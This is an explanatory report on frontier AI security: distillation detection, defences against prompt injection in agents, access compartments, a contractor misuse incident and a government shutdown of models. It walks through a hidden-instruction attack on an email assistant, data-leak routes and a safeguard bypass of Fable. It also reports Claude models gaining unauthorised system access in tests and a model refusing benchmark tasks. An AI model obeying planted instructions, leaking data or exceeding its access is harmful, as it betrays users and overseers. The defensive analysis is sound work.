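Fable 5 launched with classifiers for distillation, cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic worried that a copy of Fable could spread nearly the same abilities without its safeguards. When the distillation classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This protected the abilities that Fable had and Opus lacked, but copiers still received answers from Opus. Most of the distillation campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted Opus models. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them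 instead of sending them to Opus, and bans the accounts.

Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, then gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic credits Fable's cybersecurity safeguards for the switch, so the case is weak evidence of how well the distillation classifier works. Anthropic hasn't published how many copiers that classifier catches or how many honest customers it flags.

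A copier's requests are hard to recognise because they can be ordinary. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of businesses might send something similar. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods or coordinate the timing of their requests.

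The number of requests from a single account is a poor way to detect such campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 850 per account on average, which a company running an automated customer-service system could easily exceed. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Those requests came from real customers with real problems, so their wording would not have exposed Moonshot either.

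The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. An honest start-up could trigger both warnings on the day it launches a popular product. Anthropic can ask suspicious accounts to verify their identity before it bans them, which gives the start-up a way to clear itself. Identity checks offer less protection against a copier who uses login details stolen from a legitimate business, and none against one who buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, because that copier never uses Claude directly.

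## Which tools should an agent have when it handles untrusted material?

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker only has to write something that an agent reads, so vetting users and guarding the weights do not stop it. Developers therefore have to decide which tools an agent may use while it handles other people's emails, web pages and documents. The attacker is usually not a customer, so the restrictions fall on honest users.

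### An email assistant under attack

Suppose an accountant has an assistant that reads incoming email, opens clients' tax files and sends messages. A stranger writes to ask about fees and adds a line in white text telling the assistant to send the latest tax return to another address. The accountant then asks for a summary of the morning's email:

1. The email tool fetches the stranger's message, and the software adds it to the same sequence of tokens as the accountant's request.
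2. The model takes the hidden line for part of its task.
3. It opens the tax file.
4. It sends the file to the attacker and writes the summary.

The accountant gets the summary and may not notice anything wrong. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source.

Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95 per cent of such attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to let almost no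 attacks through. A safer approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens.

In the accountant's case, the developer could remove any one of three powers.

| Power removed | Protection gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email from strangers | The hidden line never reaches the model | Summarising the whole inbox, answering new clients |
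| Opening private files | The attacker cannot get the tax return | Answering clients' questions about their own tax |
| Sending messages | The assistant cannot email the file to anyone | Replying without the accountant's help |

Each of these protections has gaps. Even if the assistant reads only email from known clients, an attacker can take over a client's account, or a client might forward a stranger's message. Taking away the tax files still leaves the inbox, which is private too. Willison's example is an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages. To remove private data completely, the developer would have to show the assistant only the stranger's message.

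Removing the assistant's ability to send email would probably inconvenience the accountant least, since it could still draft replies for the accountant to check. But an agent can leak data without an email tool. It might load an image from the attacker's website using a web address that contains the stolen text, or show the user a link that sends the text when clicked. The developer has to block these routes too. Even then, the hidden line could make the assistant write a false summary, perhaps with the wrong bank details for a client.

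### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing its user's data, so he advises users never to combine them, though any two are acceptable under this test.

A single tool can expose an agent to untrusted material, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public comments written by anyone, open private projects and publish changes. Companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the way data gets out. They cannot do this for users who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, because nobody checks the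 combination of tools.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker might instead want an agent to delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property to include any power to change things. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

- It processes untrusted material.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
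- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

| Agent | What it can do freely | What Meta limits |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources |
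| Research assistant | Read any website and fill in forms | It runs in a sealed-off browser without the user's saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Use and change a company's live systems | It reads only material from trusted authors |

An agent can also switch pairs during a task. The research assistant could search the web first, then lose its outside connection for good before it opens company files. Hidden instructions from a website might still influence it, but it couldn't send the files out.

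Such designs depend on working barriers, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that test environments thought to be isolated were not.

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted material and the power to change things as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. For instance, a malicious page could get the research assistant to post spam through the forms it fills in. Meta changed the diagram, and one of the rule's creators described the rule as a minimum standard for preventing the worst outcomes.

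The exception for supervised agents is a bigger weakness in practice, because many of the most useful assistants need all three properties. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective when agents work in the background. An accountant whose assistant asks for permission 60 times a day may well approve the message that contains the tax return.

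### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", lets an agent keep all its tools but prevents untrusted text from determining how the agent uses them. Debenedetti and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

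Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the system with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A trusted model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
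2. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the trusted model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only return a piece of data, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it gets the label "untrusted" as well.
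5. Before each action, the interpreter applies rules to these labels. It might send the reminder if the address is already in the user's contacts and otherwise ask the user.

A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the email cannot add one. The attacker could still trick that model into returning the wrong address for Bob, which was the flaw in Willison's original proposal. The labels and rules are meant to catch this.

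Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts. Some of the accounts contain attacks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and protected each agent with CaMeL, using its separation of planning from reading but no rules on actions.

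| Model | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

The task figures for Fable cover only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52, perhaps because it recognised that the test was about attacks. CaMeL reduced the two strongest models' performance much less than the others', probably because they were better at writing a complete plan in advance.

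Most of the failures happened because a CaMeL agent has to plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program. CaMeL is particularly unsuited to requests such as "do everything on Alice's list", where the untrusted text contains the steps.

The stronger models resisted most of these attacks without CaMeL, so the test is a poor measure of how much CaMeL would protect them. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each defence. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero, but 8.2 per cent of the generated ones still worked. The filter also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, so filtering is not always the less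 disruptive option.

### Where CaMeL's protection stops

All the successful attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the way agents pass work to one another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack. The first agent fetched the records from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its trusted model read the hidden instruction and planned the email to the outsider.

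When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded in their tests, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0 per cent of the harmless tasks.

CaMeL's rules are also hard to set. Instead of an instruction, an attacker can plant false information, such as a wrong account number on an invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules and never with a stricter set that also checked what went into the agent's final answer. Other defences let through between 22.2 and 50.0 per cent of these attacks.

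Strict rules also block more legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its rules were switched on. CaMeL's small loss of completed tasks in the comparison of newer models therefore applies only to its weaker form, and an organisation that also wants protection against false data should expect a larger loss.

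Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the program changes it, but not when the program leaves it alone. An unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not low, and the program can send it to an outsider. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with mathematically proven tracking. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

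Another improvement is to check the whole plan before running any of it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT detects it before the program runs and has the planning model repair the program.

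Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect in this way, because the trusted model has to plan for screens it cannot see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the trusted model write programs averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. These agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could also steer them down a branch already in the plan. For example, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the agent was expecting, and the agent clicked it.

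### Permissions for each task

A simpler approach lets one model plan and read as usual, but gives it only the tool permissions the current task needs. This applies the principle of least privilege to each request instead of to the agent as a whole. The accountant's assistant could send email when asked to write to a client, but not while summarising the inbox.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), works this way. Their example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

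1. A language model turns the request into a first set of permissions. The agent may search for that one email and do nothing else.
2. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The language model proposes permission to read those emails and post to Slack. Ordinary software, which no hidden instruction can persuade, works out that this would widen the agent's powers and holds it back for approval.
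3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model limits posting to that name. This narrows the agent's powers, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent has no permission to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the language model is fooled into proposing that permission, the proposal needs approval too.

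On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent using GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little effect on harmless tasks, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of permission changes needed approval, which should cause less approval fatigue than asking the user to confirm every action.

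Progent can do the task on Alice's list, which CaMeL cannot, but it depends more on the person who approves the changes. Alice's request to use Slack and the attacker's request to use email both arrive in messages, and the reviewer has to tell them apart. Progent also checks only the agent's tool calls, so a false summary would get through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that a malicious message might persuade the language model to loosen the permissions. The approval step protects against such loosening only if somebody reviews the request.

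An attacker might also misuse a permitted tool, perhaps by changing the recipient of a payment the user requested. *ToolFence* (2026) therefore fixes more details in advance, including where the recipient's name may come from and how much the agent may spend. It reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to almost none.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, also check each action against rules. Their system gives the agent a reference number and a short summary in place of a private document, and a separate program sends the document only if the request exactly matches the action approved under the rules. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, SecureClaw completed 60.8 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 70.1 per cent for an undefended agent, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.48 to 0.64 per cent. In a separate test with the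 same model, *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent.

CaMeL's result with such a small model probably overstates how much performance it loses today, since stronger models lost much less in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. CaMeL's strict separation makes it the better choice for predictable work with serious consequences, such as paying invoices from a fixed list of suppliers. Task permissions suit work where the agent has to discover what to do next.

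Both work best when the user's request is specific. If the user asks the agent to pay £200 to a named plumber, the software can block every other payment, but a request to "deal with my bills" gives it little basis for blocking any. *AutoDojo* measured a similar effect in an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks in its banking tests succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9 per cent when the request was fully specified.

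### What companies have withheld from agents

Companies selling agents to the public have mostly used simpler limits. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without memory, the feature that carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. The agent read websites that anyone could have written, and a malicious page might have contained instructions to reveal what it remembered. Without memory, users had to repeat their preferences for each task. The protection was partial, because a user could still log the agent into an email account that held private messages.

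By October OpenAI was offering both an agent and a form of memory in its Atlas browser. Willison describes an experimental agent mode that could navigate web pages, and "browser memories" of what the user had read. OpenAI had previously withheld memory, but in the browser at least, it now let users view their memories and choose whether to have them.

Developers also limit which sites browser agents can use and what actions they can take. OpenAI did not let Atlas's agent download files or install browser extensions, and made it pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Anthropic blocked its first browser agent, Claude for Chrome, from some categories of site, including financial services, and had it ask before making purchases or publishing anything. Blocking banks protects a user's money from malicious web pages, but it also prevents harmless tasks such as sorting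 last month's spending. It does not protect private messages on sites the agent can still visit.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in February 2026, closes routes through which data could leave. It is meant for people who are especially likely to be targets, such as executives. In this mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of contacting live sites, so a malicious page cannot get it to send stolen text to the attacker's server. OpenAI also turns off some other tools. Users give up current information and some of ChatGPT's ability to act for them, so the setting would be a poor default for everyone. A saved page can still contain a hidden instruction that makes the answer wrong.

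Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, for Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, 2026, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). In this mode, an automated check replaces many requests for the user's permission. That may be safer than asking a programmer who approves everything, but it again relies on an AI system to recognise an attack. A programmer whose agent reads code from strangers still has good reason to keep passwords and customer records where the agent cannot access them.

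## How do developers divide secrets among staff, contractors and testers?

An AI company has to share its secrets with the people who build and test its models. Engineers handle the weights, contractors rate unfinished models' answers, and outside testers look for dangerous abilities. To limit the damage any of them could do, companies compartmentalise their secrets, dividing them so that no person, firm or program holds more than it needs.

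| Secret | Who needs it | What a leak could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The servers that run the model and a few engineers | Running the model without safeguards |
| Training methods | Researchers on the project | Building a similar model |
| An unreleased model | Staff, contractors and testers who try it out | Using abilities the company has withheld |
| Details of safeguards | Safety staff and some testers | Finding ways around the safeguards |

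Insiders can do harm without copying any weights. For example, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI.

### Project access and two-person approval

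OpenAI divides its secrets by project, a practice known as "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that the company introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes these details to a July 2025 Financial Times article that relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security but that it was not responding to a specific breach.

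The company reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025. Tenting can protect training methods, but it would not have stopped the distillation OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because distillation needs only a model's answers.

Anthropic has published more about how it guards its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system called two-party control:

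1. An employee who needs access to the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason.
2. A second person approves the request when the employee makes it.
3. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

When access to the weights requires a second person's approval, an attacker who takes over one account cannot reach them with that account alone. If the attacker had an independent 1 in 100 chance of taking over each account, the chance of taking over both would be 1 in 10,000. The protection is probably weaker in practice, because a busy colleague may approve a request from someone they know without checking the reason.

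Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code and lets its computers run only approved programs. To avoid slowing its engineers too much, it uses Claude to help review routine changes.

Anthropic designed these measures to stop "basic" insiders, meaning staff with no access to the systems that process weights. It left a large gap by excluding staff who had such access, or could request it, from the standard's scope. Two-party control makes theft harder for these staff too, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop them.

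A stricter option is to move the most valuable work to isolated machines. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose through isolation, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives no figure for the loss.

Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, the company's monitoring did not yet cover all staff or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Central records should make a dishonest insider easier to catch, but they also bring together the secrets that compartments are meant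 to separate, so anyone who broke into them could learn about every project.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group of outsiders had begun using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it and Project Glasswing. The group's members shared information about unreleased models in a private online channel.

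One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. The group used its knowledge of Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) adds that this knowledge came from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access.

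What the members did with the model is less certain. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the members used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* mentions simple tasks such as making websites.

Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. It told CBS News that it had found no breach beyond those systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

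In August Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. This is probably the same incident that Bloomberg reported, since both accounts involve contractors, Mythos Preview and about two weeks of access in April, though The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* does not connect them.

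| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Contractors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work | Anthropic |
| The model was exposed for about two weeks, without its biology classifiers | Anthropic |
| Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it | Anthropic |
| Outsiders got in on launch day | Bloomberg |
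| They used information from the Mercor leak | Bloomberg |
| They did not use the model for cyberattacks | Bloomberg's unnamed source |

The 90-minute response was fast, but Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. Without the tip, the access might have lasted much longer.

### Why contractors were the weakest compartment

Anthropic's protections for its weights seem to have worked, but the contractors did not need the weights to use Mythos Preview. The company's 2025 security standard required partners to match its own controls, such as audit logs, checks against insider threats and approval by more than one person. Those rules were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model, but a contractor who can only send it prompts can still misuse it.

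The August disclosure also reported a much larger failure on the same platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any of the platforms' traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged dangerous requests for reviewers.

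The Next Web reports that outside firms had vetted these people, and that many of the firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms. It had chosen Glasswing's members individually, but relied on its suppliers to vet this far larger group.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations, and found a handful that were possibly dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although staff would not have seen any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 missed.

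Giving each contractor only the access their job required, a principle called least privilege, would have reduced the risk. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, but people who only compare two finished answers do not need that access. Anthropic could have limited unfiltered conversations to the much smaller number of contractors whose job was to test the safeguards.

Partners who build tests can also leave security gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes their internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September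 the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such tests, all built by the same partner.

The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic missed it for roughly three months. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. As with the contractors, Anthropic seems to have found the problem because of outside news, after its own monitoring had missed it.

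### How much access do outside testers need?

Compartments can also keep out the people who might find such faults. A tester who can only send prompts sees what a model does but not why. If the model refuses every question about making a toxin, the tester may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or refuses only the wordings they tried. A tester who can fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards has a much better chance of finding out.

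Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. They sort safeguards by risk instead of by level, so the last column below matches the safeguards to the levels where they seem most useful.

| Level | What the tester gets | Main risks | Useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, or black-box | Answers to prompts and basic documents | Jailbreaks, copying through repeated questions | Accounts that expire, session logs, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
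| AL2, or grey-box | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, fuller documents and some internal data | Removal of safeguards, hidden changes to the model | Sealed-off fine-tuning, access limited to the task |
| AL3, or white-box | Weights, training data and the developer's own findings | Theft of weights, accidental leaks | Protected hardware, systems that block exports, staff screening |

They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because a hidden change could affect everyone who uses the model later. But even AL1 carries some risk. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview apparently could only send prompts and read the answers.

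These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They consulted 39 people, including staff of AI companies, and Google supported the project. Companies have disclosed too few incidents to calculate how often each kind of access leads to harm.

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model shows why AL3 needs technical protection as well as trust. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A developer can reduce this risk by letting testers run experiments on the weights inside protected hardware without receiving a copy, but testers can then use only the tools the developer allows there.

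Contracts can protect both developers and testers. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring testers to report dangerous dual-use abilities within a set number of hours and destroy data after the work, while developers would promise in return not to hold them liable for research done in good faith. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but no agreement exists on what that means.

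Anthropic has instead committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, with deeper access than outsiders usually get. This avoids sending secrets to another firm's computers. But it could make the evaluators dependent on the company they are judging. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how to fund them and protect their independence.

### Should developers publish how their safeguards work?

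Anthropic withholds details of the biological threats it worries about most because it fears encouraging people to attempt them. It also removes passages from its public safety documents to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping attackers. Anthropic lets all full-time employees, the board and the trustees read the complete *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whereas OpenAI's tents also separate staff from one another.

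Developers have a strong reason to withhold details that would save an attacker work. Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. Safety classifiers do not meet that standard, since anyone with a copy could privately test disguised requests until one got through. A list of the classifier's known mistakes would be almost as useful to an attacker as a copy.

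But secrecy protects less if attackers can quickly find the weaknesses themselves. In October Anthropic reported that an automated system for attacking its biology classifiers had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its bug bounties. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. An attacker with a similar system might not need inside information, although repeated attempts on a live service would be easier to detect.

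Publishing also lets other companies copy good safeguards and look for the same mistakes. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps, and its own review after OpenAI's disclosure suggests this can work. An account of what went wrong gives attackers little help once the company has closed the gap.

Outsiders otherwise have to rely on what the company chooses to reveal. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for removing a whole incident that was especially informative about the model's behaviour, when the company could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair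 but published the report without fixing these problems. Claude was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and this conflict of interest makes its criticisms a poor substitute for an independent review.

Developers can compromise by showing the full text to outside reviewers who can publish their conclusions. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave all the redacted passages to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR has also publicly criticised the company. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

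Such a review can test the company's reasoning without revealing its secrets to attackers, but it covers only what the company shows the reviewers. The February report had overlooked the contractors' platforms, and Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed at the time from very low to low.

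## Can governments decide who gets access?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. It had relied on export law, which Congress wrote with goods, software and technical information in mind.

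### From the executive order to the shutdown

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and to choose those partners with officials. One clause rules out using this part of the order to justify compulsory licensing of new models.

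Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June, after the government had helped test the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person lived. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company cut off all its customers that evening.

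Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, while Fable stayed offline. The permission covered a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

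OpenAI had accepted similar limits without a directive. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring it and provides no hearing or appeal. Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

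### What the Amazon researchers found

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, describes the method as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix it. The statement mentions only minor flaws that were already known. The company's account of 30 June mentions the exploit code.

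Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws. All eight models it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If the results are right, the bypass gave an attacker no added capability. The results also undercut the government's stated fear about China, since Moonshot is a Chinese company.

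These tests cover what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable, not how much further someone could have pushed the same method, and the model behind the safeguard was far better at writing exploits than any of the eight models. Anthropic judged that the method worked only on requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless. But before Fable went on sale, the UK AI Security Institute had got it to carry out several steps of an attack at least some of the time. The government therefore had some reason to worry about Fable's safeguards, though the Amazon report was weak evidence for that concern.

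In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick justified the government's decision by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic says he gave no details. According to Axios, the administration also claimed that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns. Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest defence in July. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a congressional committee the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

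CAISI's researchers later tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, although even the strongest available safeguards can be too weak for the model they protect. The improved classifier blocks the Amazon method in over 99 per cent of cases. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

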